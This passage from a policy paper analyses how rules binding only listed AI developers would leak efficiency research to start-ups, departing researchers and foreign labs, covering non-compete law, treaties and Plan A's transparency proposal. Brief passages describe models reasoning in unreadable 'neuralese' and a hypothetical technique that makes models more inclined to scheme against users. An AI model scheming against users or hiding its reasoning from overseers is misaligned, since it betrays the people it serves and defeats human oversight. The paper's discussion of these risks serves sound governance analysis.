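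Suppose the rule cuts total effort to 44% of its former level, and outsiders then triple their effort each year. Efficiency improves only 1.9-fold in the first year. Because slower progress leaves more of the easy discoveries still to be made, the annual gain recovers to 2.4-fold in the second year and almost 2.8-fold in the third. A tenfold gain takes 2.8 years, compared with 18.6 years if outsiders' effort stays constant.

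The growth of outside research could matter more than its current share. Spending by start-ups and foreign companies could triple every year for a while, though university budgets don't grow that fast. Lawmakers who relied on a single estimate of the outside share could be badly wrong within a few years.

### How automated research changes the outside share

AI agents can speed up efficiency research both inside and outside the covered developers. Covered developers have the best unreleased models and the most chips for experiments, so their research will probably accelerate more. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with that. The share of progress that comes from outside the covered developers would then fall.

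Leakage can grow even as outsiders' share of progress shrinks. Suppose outsiders initially produce 30% of progress, and agents then double the pace of covered developers' research and make outsiders 50% faster. Outsiders now contribute 0.45 times the original total rate and covered developers 1.4 times, so the outside share falls to 24%. If the rule then stops all covered research, with no relocation and full take-up, efficiency still improves 1.6-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold without the agents.

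How much outsiders gain from coding agents depends on what limits their research. A professor with plenty of ideas but no time to program them could benefit greatly. One who is waiting for chips would benefit much less, because the agent's experiments need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues identify both the computing used for experiments and the computing that runs the agents as possible bottlenecks. A chip shortage would hold outsiders back less on methods that need only small experiments than on scale-dependent ones.

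Coding agents have spread well beyond the leading developers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The count covers every kind of software, so it is only weak evidence about efficiency research.

Automated research might eventually speed itself up without any extra people or chips, and progress would then no longer have a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, though they think it has been rising. That estimate draws on engineers at AI companies, and outsiders with fewer chips might be further from the 15% threshold.

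Agents would also make it easier for research to move outside the covered developers. A start-up could rent agents and chips instead of hiring a team of experienced researchers, so research could leave a covered developer even if few of its staff did. The strongest agents run on covered developers' own servers, and those companies could refuse to sell them for efficiency research, but they could not withdraw models that people have already downloaded.

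## Researchers who leave and the companies they found

How much of the covered developers' research moves elsewhere because of the rule depends on whether researchers want to leave, what work they could do after leaving, and whether the law lets them do it.

### Why the rule would encourage people to leave

Suppose OpenAI becomes a covered developer, and one of its engineers has been improving filters for duplicate text. She can switch to permitted work such as safety testing, or continue the same research at a start-up, where it is legal. The rule makes the start-up more attractive because the best-equipped laboratories no longer compete with her, so a discovery stays valuable for longer. If OpenAI spends about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, as projected, a method that saves a tenth of that is worth $1.9 billion a year to OpenAI alone.

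She can earn that money only if covered developers may use what she finds. Radical Ventures, which invests in AI start-ups, expects a typical research start-up to become part of a larger company. A freeze on new methods would remove the richest buyers, so it would reduce relocation as well as take-up, although the leakage formula treats the two as independent.

Some evidence suggests that researchers leave when a company narrows what they can work on. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. Over that period, the company began holding back some sensitive papers for six months and concentrated on its Gemini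 models. One former engineer said that people who thought they were joining a research laboratory suddenly had to build products. But staff also mentioned low morale, generous offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the restrictions.

### What a researcher takes along

The engineer keeps her general skill, which no practical rule can take away. She also remembers unpublished results. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. The method for making a good filter, for example, might fit in a paragraph.

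Her memory of failed experiments is also valuable. Suppose her team tested 50 ideas, each for 10,000 chip-hours, and two worked. At $2 per chip-hour, a newcomer would spend $1 million to repeat the search, while she could confirm the two good ideas for $40,000.

When researchers leave, the developer keeps its code, training data, unreleased models and chips. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), even famous founders need huge amounts of compute, access to data and investors who tolerate long losses. Radical Ventures thinks guaranteed access to chips now limits these companies more than money does. Still, a well-funded start-up that spent $600 million on renting H100s at $2 per chip per hour could use about 34,000 of them for a year. That is only 2.4% of the research chips at the example developer with two million chips, but it is enough to run more than 4,000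 eight-chip experiments at once.

Unpublished results lose their value as public methods improve, so the better the rule works at slowing outside progress, the longer a departing researcher's secrets stay useful. If outside methods improve threefold a year, they take about seven and a half months to match a secret that halves training compute. If the rule slows that improvement to 1.6-fold a year, they take about a year and a half.

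### Companies founded since 2024

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 research-led start-ups that have raised $40 billion since 2024. Radical has stakes in several of them, but a narrower count reported in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) still includes 29 companies that have raised $23 billion. More than 40 of the founders in Radical's count came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier laboratories combined.

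Discovery Loop is the clearest case of research that could escape an actor-based rule. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to found it. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the company's AI agents propose experiments, run them and learn from the results, starting with its own machine-learning work. The company had 43 staff when it announced its first funding round in December. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports that it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models and infrastructure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was among the investors. The sample funding clause would forbid that investment if Alphabet were a covered developer.

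Two other companies have similar aims. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 and founded Mirendil, which wants to sell AI that does the work of an AI researcher. The big laboratories use their own models for this work, but their terms of service prohibit outsiders from doing the same, according to Dina (2026) in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 to found Core Automation, which plans to develop new learning algorithms and network designs that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The company has hired from DeepMind and Anthropic, Axios (2026) reports.

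Other founders have left AI research for different industries. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, now runs a company that automates drug chemistry (Stanciuc (2026), *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Bob McGrew, once OpenAI's research chief, builds AI for factories (Dina (2026), *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*).

| Company | Founders' previous employer | Money raised | Would its research count as efficiency research? |
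|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI (Ilya Sutskever) | $1 billion in its first four months | Unknown; it has published nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI (Mira Murati) | $2 billion in its first round | Probably some of it |
| Ineffable Intelligence | DeepMind (David Silver) | $1.1 billion | Probably some of it; it works on reinforcement learning |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | $200 million | Yes |
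| Core Automation | OpenAI | Seeking up to $500 million | Yes |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Warp Sciences | OpenAI | $215 million | No |
| Arda | OpenAI | $232 million | No |

Investors also back efficiency research by people without a famous former employer. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory with about two dozen staff and no product, raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train models with much less data. According to The Decoder, the company estimates that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data to learn than current models do. All these companies raised money without a rule holding back their largest competitors.

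Some of the people who leave later return to large companies. About a third of Thinking Machines' team has left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a Russian report on the company's plans to raise another $5 billion. If covered developers could not offer efficiency research, fewer of these people would return to them.

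### How many researchers matter

Scher estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of relevant researchers. The lower end comes from the MIRI draft treaty, in which Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or papers for six models, then rounded up to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, though many of them probably don't work on training methods. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

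A much smaller group may matter most. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that it numbers in the hundreds. In 2025 David Luan, who led Amazon's laboratory for general AI, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model.

If 5,000 people contribute equally to covered research, 1,000 of them would have to leave to move a fifth of it outside the rules, enough to staff 40 companies of 25 people each. If 150 people do most of the important work, only 30 would have to leave, which is fewer than Discovery Loop already employs.

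Much of the relocation could come from ordinary turnover. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These moves would not take research outside the rule if it covered all four companies. But suppose a tenth of covered staff leave each year, and the 60% of leavers who now join such rivals choose unlicensed companies instead so that they can continue their research. After three years, 18% of the original staff would have moved outside the rule, even if it persuaded nobody else to quit. A tenth a year is a plausible rate. Fortune (2025) cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired in the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%.

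A rule that binds only named developers would also have to keep up with where talented people work. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, reconstructed moves between employers from 2010 to 2022. The top 10% of firms by AI hiring made 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But in the United States, only 73% of the most central firms in the network of AI workers' moves kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other workers. The data cover all kinds of AI jobs and end before most of the recent start-ups were founded.

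### The law on changing jobs

A non-compete agreement is a contract that forbids an employee from joining or starting a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most of them since 1872. The main exception is for owners who sell a business. Since 2024, the state's law has explicitly applied to agreements that employees signed in other states. A covered developer in California therefore can't use a contract to stop its engineers from leaving to found a rival. Congress could impose a waiting period by statute, which would override state law.

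Rules in other states vary. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban almost all non-competes nationwide, but a federal court in Texas set the ban aside that August. The agency dropped its appeals on September 5, 2025, and said it would challenge individual agreements instead (Paul, Weiss). It formally removed the rule in February 2026 (Orrick, 2026). A bipartisan bill, the Workforce Mobility Act, would ban nearly all non-competes by statute (American Compass, 2026).

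British courts enforce non-competes if they are reasonable and protect a legitimate business interest. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some DeepMind staff in Britain had to wait six months or a year before joining a competitor, while the company kept paying them. These paid waits are the closest existing model for a cooling-off period in AI research. But DeepMind uses them to protect its own competitive position, and employees can do the same work for a rival once the wait ends.

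Trade-secret law restricts what people take rather than where they work. Federal trade-secret law bars courts from restricting someone's new job merely because of what that person knows. In 2016 Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project and founded Otto, which Uber soon bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, alleging that he had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files. Unlike an idea someone remembers, the downloads left a record. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. AI companies now bring similar claims. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI engineers to obtain secrets such as source code. OpenAI denied the allegation.

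Public officials face narrower limits. Former US officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. These rules mostly restrict contact with the government, so a former official can often still advise a company they can't represent. Procurement law also bars an official who awarded a contract worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from that contractor for a year.

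People who work on nuclear weapons have a lifelong duty to keep design information secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, so the restriction doesn't depend on who employed the scientist. A retired weapons designer can teach physics or join any company but can't disclose a design. Governments also set up the International Science and Technology Center in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons researchers for peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their expertise. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for monitoring where AI researchers work after a ban.

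### What happens when states enforce non-competes

American states have often changed how strictly they enforce non-competes, so economists compare what happens in those states with what happens elsewhere. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied every such change from 1991 to 2014. They found that patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16% to 19% over the ten years after an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement. A later version of the paper, *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, also found that companies spent more on research, but inventors changed jobs less and people founded fewer businesses. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, used a similar method and found a 13% fall in patents, mainly at established companies. In a revised version, the fall was larger for the most novel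 patents.

Most economists would count these losses as a harm of non-competes, but a government trying to slow efficiency research would want them. The losses are modest, though. If stricter enforcement slowed efficiency progress by the same 16% to 19%, a threefold yearly gain would become about 2.5-fold. Patents are also a poor measure of AI training methods, which companies often keep secret or publish instead of patenting.

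The studies disagree about how non-competes affect new companies. The economists who summarise their results in ProMarket find little evidence that stricter enforcement reduces the number of new businesses overall, although labour mobility falls sharply. *Screening Spinouts?* helps to explain the difference. It uses data on 5.5 million new firms and separates those whose founders stayed in their former employer's industry from the rest. Stricter enforcement was associated with fewer same-industry firms but had no effect on the number of other new firms. The same-industry firms that people still founded were larger, had higher-paid founders and were more likely to survive their first years. Non-competes may therefore discourage weak founders more than strong ones. A rule that halved the number of AI spinouts might stop much less than half of their research, because someone like Jeff Dean can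 afford to wait a year or pay lawyers.

There is less evidence on where people go. *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance* (He and Wintoki, 2026) finds that more productive inventors moved towards more productive companies when enforcement of non-competes weakened. Today those companies would often be the largest AI developers. Under an actor-based rule, someone who wanted to work on efficiency would have to choose a company the rule doesn't cover. None of these studies examines a rule that forbids a type of research at one employer and allows it at another.

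### Three rules for a 20-person spinout

Suppose 20 people found a company to make training cheaper. Twelve have just left the same covered developer, where eight worked on training efficiency, two on safety and two on products. The remaining eight founders come from universities. Two of the efficiency researchers know an unpublished method that halves training compute. The spinout has no common ownership with the developer, so the rules on affiliates don't apply to it.

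**A paid cooling-off period** would bar anyone who worked on training methods from doing efficiency research elsewhere for a year, while their old employer kept paying them. The eight efficiency researchers would have to wait, but the other twelve could start immediately. Paying the eight $500,000 each would cost the developer $4 million, a small expense for it. The spinout would lose 96 of its 720 person-months over three years, or 13%.

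The one-year delay would do little to slow overall progress. In the earlier case, where outsiders produce 30% of progress, a fifth of covered research relocates, and covered developers can use everything, efficiency improves 11-fold in five years. If all relocated research starts a year late, it still improves 9.6-fold, compared with 5.2-fold if nothing relocates. The unpublished method would also stay valuable for a year and a half, longer than the delay. A longer delay would work better, but a researcher who spent three years away from a fast-moving field might never catch up.

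**A duty attached to specific results** would let all 20 start work at once. When a researcher left, the developer would give the regulator a sealed, dated description of the unpublished methods that person knew. The researcher could not use or disclose them for three years, unless someone published them first. In the example, only the method that halves training compute would be off limits. The developer would have a strong reason to watch for breaches, because the methods are also commercially valuable.

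The developer would also have a reason to list hundreds of vague ideas to frighten people out of leaving, so the regulator should accept only methods the developer has tested and can describe precisely. The spinout would need dated notes in case one of its university researchers found the same method independently. The duty can't cover failed experiments in practice, because nobody can prove why a researcher decided not to try an idea. The duty would also matter less over time, because once covered developers had stopped their own efficiency research, the people leaving them would have few new secrets to take.

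**Coverage by share of former staff** would treat a new company as a covered developer if, say, more than a quarter of its staff had left a covered developer in the past three years. The spinout's share is 60%, so it could do no efficiency research. But it could avoid the rule by hiring 28 more people from elsewhere, which would bring the share down to exactly a quarter, or by splitting into several companies or keeping some of the former staff as contractors. A company just below the limit would turn down the next applicant from OpenAI, even for work unrelated to efficiency.

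Lawmakers could count only the people who direct the research, much as California's campaign-finance rule depends on who directs contributions. Hiring junior staff would then not change the count. The founders could still appoint a professor as nominal head of research, so officials would have to find out who really made the decisions.

| | Paid cooling-off | Duty on specific results | Share of former staff |
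|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start efficiency research at once | 12 of the 20 | All 20 | Nobody |
| Research time lost in three years | 13% | None | All, unless the company restructures |
| The unpublished method | Available after a year, unless trade-secret law forbids it | Off limits for three years or until someone publishes it | Off limits with everything else |
| Easiest way around the rule | Wait | Rely on memories of what failed | Hire 28 more people |

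The duty on specific results is the fairest of these rules and has the best precedents, which come from trade-secret law and nuclear secrecy. Lawmakers could add a paid waiting period for the few people who know a listed method, two of the 20 in the example. Researchers could still take their general skill with them, though, and that is probably most of what a good researcher brings to a new company. Coverage by share would restrict more research in theory, but founders could easily avoid it, and it would punish people for where they used to work. Lawmakers should probably accept that much research will relocate, and use licensing and the transfer provisions to control its use in the largest models.

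The licence would eventually matter to the spinouts too, because some could afford training runs large enough to need one. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs at least $56 million, which a company like Discovery Loop could pay from its first funding round.

### Safety departures and whistleblowers

People also leave AI companies because they think their employer is careless. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how senior researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic between December 2020 and February 2021. A staff-share rule would have covered Anthropic from its first day.

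An exemption for people who leave over safety would not solve this. Before co-founding Anthropic, Jared Kaplan worked at OpenAI on how models improve with more compute and data, and that research became the basis of Anthropic's strategy for building larger models. The founders left in protest over safety, and they also took a large amount of research skill to a new competitor. Officials could not have separated the protest from the transfer of skill by asking about motives, and an exemption would have let through the most consequential spinout so far.

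Restricting particular work is better than restricting particular people. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. An ordinary non-compete could have delayed him, but a cooling-off period limited to efficiency research would not have affected his safety work. The two safety researchers in the example could also start immediately under that rule, as long as the spinout assigned them to safety work.

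Any secrecy duty could also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. A sealed list of secrets could similarly deter researchers from reporting a dangerous project if they feared that describing it would break the rule. American trade-secret law already protects people who confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected crime. The MIRI draft goes further and voids any contract term that would limit a protected disclosure. An actor-based rule should do the same and let researchers describe listed methods to inspectors.

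During a paid cooling-off period, the developer could threaten to stop paying a researcher who talks. To prevent this, lawmakers could require the developer to deposit the full year's salary with the regulator on the day the researcher leaves. The regulator could interview the researcher at the same time. Scher recommends interviews for finding secret projects, and people who have just left are well placed to say whether their old employer was still doing forbidden research.

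## Developers and research groups in other countries

A list of covered developers can be national or international. A national rule needs no other government's consent, but it leaves every foreign laboratory free to find methods that weaken a compute cap. For example, the United States might stop efficiency research at OpenAI while Moonshot, a Chinese developer, continues its own. Under an international rule, each country would list its own developers and enforce the restrictions on them.

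### How far behind foreign developers are

Chinese models are close behind American ones. Finke puts the gap at about seven months, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the American lead was something like six months. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, but not all are. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3-Max in 2025 without its weights.

China also has less compute. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra counts America's compute advantage as a big part of its lead. Kokotajlo guesses that a tenfold cut in compute makes AI research about three times slower. China's shortfall probably hurts most for methods that need large experiments. Chinese laboratories have plenty of chips for small ones, and a company that can't buy more chips has an extra reason to use the ones it has efficiently.

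The gap limits how long the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead. If American law capped training compute and froze the methods that licensed developers may use, so that their best models stopped improving, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months at their present pace. Kokotajlo describes a milder option in which American companies give up only a few months of their lead. Lawmakers could also let American companies adopt whatever foreign laboratories publish. The companies would then fall behind more slowly, but foreign research would keep improving American models, which the rule was meant to prevent.

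### Would slowing American developers slow Chinese ones?

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress "largely piggybacks on US progress". He also told Lawfare that China is more likely to agree to a deal if the United States already has a good version of it at home.

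Chinese developers can borrow from American ones by reading their papers, hiring their staff, or training models on the outputs of American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* notes that the Trump administration has denounced China for reverse engineering American models. If American models stopped improving, developers who copy them would soon have nothing new to copy.

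But Chinese laboratories also invent methods, such as DeepSeek's latent attention. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, shows how hard it can be to separate borrowing from invention. OpenAI had already released a reasoning model, o1, but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek then published a way to train such a model with reinforcement learning. One version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, without first studying worked examples. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI that the idea could work, but it had to find its own method.

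Barnett counted 17 methods in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek took 12, or 71%, from others. That is a rough ceiling on the share borrowed from covered American developers, because some of the 12 came from universities or from companies outside the United States. If new results from covered American developers account for half of Chinese progress, Chinese developers would need 14 months instead of seven to catch up with American models that had stopped improving. At 70%, they would need almost two years. At first they would probably catch up faster than these figures imply, because they could still use everything that American companies had already published.

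An actor-based rule would also leave much American research available to foreign developers, such as the online contest that produced Muon. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore more convincing for a slowdown of all American research than for a rule that binds a handful of companies. The Chinese government might also respond to an American pause by spending more on its own research. A national rule would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat, but less than it slowed American ones.

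### Offices and subsidiaries abroad

A national rule also has to deal with the foreign offices of American companies. Chinchilla scaling came from DeepMind, which is based in London. Residual connections, a component of the transformer, came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. If the rule covered only research done in the United States, Google could move its efficiency team to London and bring the results back, unless the transfer provisions prevented it.

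American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the rule would have to explicitly cover foreign operations. Congress has extended laws abroad before, though not consistently. The embargo on Cuba binds foreign companies that Americans own or control, but many other American sanctions bind a company's foreign branches and not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. If a research rule followed the second approach, it would cover an OpenAI branch office in London, but OpenAI could avoid the rule there by incorporating the office as a British subsidiary.

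The host country may object. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered Fruehauf, an American manufacturer, to make its French subsidiary cancel a sale of trailers bound for China. French directors of the subsidiary sued, and a French court appointed an administrator to run the company and complete the sale. A British government that wanted to keep AI jobs in London could resist an American research ban in a similar way.

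A licence makes it easier for the home government to apply pressure abroad. The US government could tell an American parent company that it will lose its licence if any company in its group does forbidden research, without having to give orders to anyone in London. US inspectors would still need British permission to visit the London office, so the licence should require the parent to keep copies of its foreign research records in the United States. The home government would have much less power over staff who resign and join a British company.

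The United States could also require a licence from foreign developers that sell to American customers. This might work for a company that earns much of its revenue there. It would have little effect on a company that gives its models away, because it has few sales to lose and Americans could still download the models.

### National lists under an agreement

If other countries bound their own companies, leakage would fall. If their rules covered every foreign company in Barnett's count, the outside share would drop from 44% to 19%. By the leakage formula, a tenfold efficiency gain would then take about six years if a fifth of covered research still relocated, compared with 3.8 years under an American rule alone.

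Governments would first have to agree on which organisations to list. The best arrangement is probably a common test, such as a level of R&D compute, under which each country must list every organisation that meets it and other members can challenge omissions. Company names written into the treaty would soon be out of date, and countries left to choose for themselves would be tempted to list as few as possible. The lists would still need constant revision as companies grow, merge and split. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo expects a deal between the United States and China to involve continuous contact between hundreds of officials on each side, like the wartime coordination between Washington and Moscow.

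Under a 2006 plan, India chose which of its nuclear power reactors to open to international inspection. It opened 14 of the 22, including some still under construction, and kept the other eight outside the system. Governments might choose which AI companies to list in the same way. A state could leave a favoured company off the list because it employs many voters, because its owners have influence, or because it is the country's best hope of catching up. The unlisted company could then do efficiency research openly, without hiding its staff or chips, and quietly pass the results to listed companies in the same country.

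Military laboratories are even harder to inspect, because governments often won't admit that they exist or tell a rival where they are. The United States already excludes sites of direct national security significance from its agreement on nuclear inspections. If an AI treaty contained the same exception, each side would suspect the other of moving its best researchers into military laboratories, but without the exception, both sides might refuse to sign.

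Mutual inspection would help with large omissions. If inspectors from both sides account for most of the world's AI chips, they can ask who is using any big cluster that doesn't belong to a listed company. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. But the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, enough to run 37,500 eight-chip experiments at once. The treaty could let members demand a visit to any suspicious site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but no member used that power in the convention's first 25 years.

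Inspectors would also learn the methods they were checking. In an online discussion of a plan by the AI Futures Project, one participant worried about what would happen if Chinese and American officials were stationed in each other's laboratories and someone there discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at everything. Both governments would know the method, and either could secretly use it on a few hidden chips. The agreement would then hold only if each government was too frightened of the technology to try.

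Some countries might never sign. Finke considers an agreement between NATO members and China that leaves out states with weaker AI, and recommends that a member give four months' notice before withdrawing. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so the members could respond before an outsider overtook them. Efficiency research makes this margin less secure, because a country that already had enough chips could adopt a better training method within weeks.

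### Plan A's open research

The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI laboratories to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would start the agreement, and other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all the countries would check the results. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek could keep training models below a capability ceiling, which the United States and China would raise together.

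Plan A differs from a system of national lists mainly in what it calls total research transparency, which the *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains. All frontier research and training would take place in special data centres, separate from those that serve customers. A closed database would hold the models' weights, some of the training data and some of the settings, and no human could look at it directly. A second database would hold the code, the prompts and the written reasoning of AI agents, and members of the public could request anything in it. Everything that left the building would also go into a free public record. To prevent anyone from smuggling out weights, the centre would send out only about a megabyte of data a second and auction the use of that connection. Outsiders could rent chips inside and run experiments on the newest models, as the companies' own researchers do.

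Governments could then discuss any research that worried them and agree to ban it. They might have to decide, for example, whether to allow a new network design that learns from less data but is also easier for humans to understand. They would judge research by subject, as under the MIRI agreement, but with much more information about it.

The main argument for publishing so much is that governments would make better decisions. At present, officials who want expert advice on a secret method have to ask employees of the company they regulate, who have a conflict of interest. If the research were open, academics and rival companies could examine the same evidence and point out mistakes. Another argument is that publication would make it harder for companies or governments to abuse their power, for example by training a model to serve a hidden political agenda. Many more people could also work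 on making AI safe, and cheating would be riskier.

The argument most relevant to efficiency research is about incentives. Companies now compete to find better methods because they can keep them secret. If every rival could copy a discovery immediately, the argument goes, companies would have much less reason to look for one. The example given is "neuralese", in which a model would reason in numbers that humans can't read. Many researchers think this would be dangerous, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a competitor does. Under total transparency, a company could see that its competitors weren't exploring it and decide not to either.

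This probably overstates the effect. A company that finds a better method can still be the first to use it, and many researchers work harder when they can publish. In the discussion of Plan A, a commenter reports that Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project found the point about publishing persuasive and agreed that slowing new methods must depend mainly on regulation rather than transparency.

Transparency also spreads whatever researchers find. The paper compares three arrangements and gives very rough estimates of how much progress in methods would leak under each.

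| Arrangement | What leaves the research centre | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and documents | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, and whatever researchers remember | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models; researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |

Even total transparency would not leak all progress, because some of it consists of very large datasets, which are harder to pass on than a new network design. The Plan A team accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Its main answer is to prevent people from developing new methods and let AI improve mostly through more chips. In a reply to comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the team points out that methods spread to secret projects but chips don't.

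This makes sense if the agreement binds nearly everyone who could use the results. It works poorly if the agreement binds only a short list of developers, because every unlisted group would get most of the listed companies' methods for free.

### The Indian-company objection

One critic of Plan A doubts that governments could ban a method before it spread. In the critic's hypothetical case, India's leading AI company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use. The Indian regulator, known for leniency, has approved it. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard tests don't directly show it. They complain to the American AI agency that the paper is too vague to let them reconstruct the method.

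The agency has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias in a European model, persuasion by a Brazilian one and a floating data centre that may be harming fish. It starts talks with India over the new technique, but by the time they make progress, European developers and two American companies have probably copied it. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody wants a diplomatic fight, and everyone scales the technique up. A month later, researchers find signs that models are becoming more inclined to scheme against their users, perhaps because of the technique. The agency takes another month to alert the president, who is busy with a war and an environmental conference. When world leaders meet to discuss the technique, their own companies are already using it.

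The story is invented, but parts of it are plausible. India's government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. In March 2024 it ordered companies to get permission before deploying certain models, then withdrew the order after sharp criticism, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The critic's choice of a new dataset as the method also makes sense, because Plan A would keep some training data in the closed database, making a dataset one of the things outsiders would find hardest to examine.

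The story is unfair to Plan A in one respect. The company's code and its agents' reasoning would go into the records automatically, so the company would not get to decide how much to reveal in a paper. Outsiders could search those records as soon as they became suspicious. But this transparency would help the companies copying the technique as much as it helped the academics, and those companies wouldn't have to wait for a meeting of world leaders.

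The critic concedes that the bureaucracy would slow research somewhat, but doubts that governments could cut its pace by more than half this way. The critic also expects the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to gain ground. This is a guess, and halving the pace would still help a lot. If efficiency now triples every year, progress at half that rate would multiply it by about 1.7 a year. After five years, a fixed compute cap would then allow about 16 times the original effective compute instead of 243 times.

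National lists would work even less well for the Indian company. If India left the company off its list, the company would not need approval for the dataset or have to show anyone how it worked. The American agency could stop listed American companies from adopting the method, but it would have no grounds for complaint against the Indian company unless the treaty let the United States challenge India's omission.

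## Adding limits on subjects, chips or new entrants to a list of developers

A rule that binds only listed developers does not cover start-ups, small research groups or foreign laboratories. Lawmakers could add provisions to cover some of them, but each provision makes it harder for companies to know whether the rule binds them, or for officials to know whom to inspect.

### Naming new developers quickly

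A test based on last year's spending or revenue covers a start-up only after it has grown. Lawmakers could instead let an agency add a company to the list at once, for example when it uses 1,000 H100s for research or matches a listed developer's model with a third of the compute. The rule could then cover fast-growing spinouts and companies that stop just below a threshold. But a start-up could no longer tell from its accounts whether the rule was about to cover it, and its rivals would lobby the agency to list it.

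Designation can be slow. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators place large non-bank companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The council told the insurer MetLife in July 2013 that its review had reached the last stage, but did not designate the company until December 2014. An AI start-up could do a great deal of research in those 17 months. A federal court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, partly because the council had ignored the cost to the company.

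The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on July 23 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), has a faster procedure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says the developer could seek an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

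These orders concern particular models, but a designation power could work the same way. A company would have to stop its efficiency research on the day the agency named it, and the designation would lapse after 45 days unless the agency proved its case. The agency would need enough experts to prepare cases quickly. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill on this point.

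### Counting experimental compute

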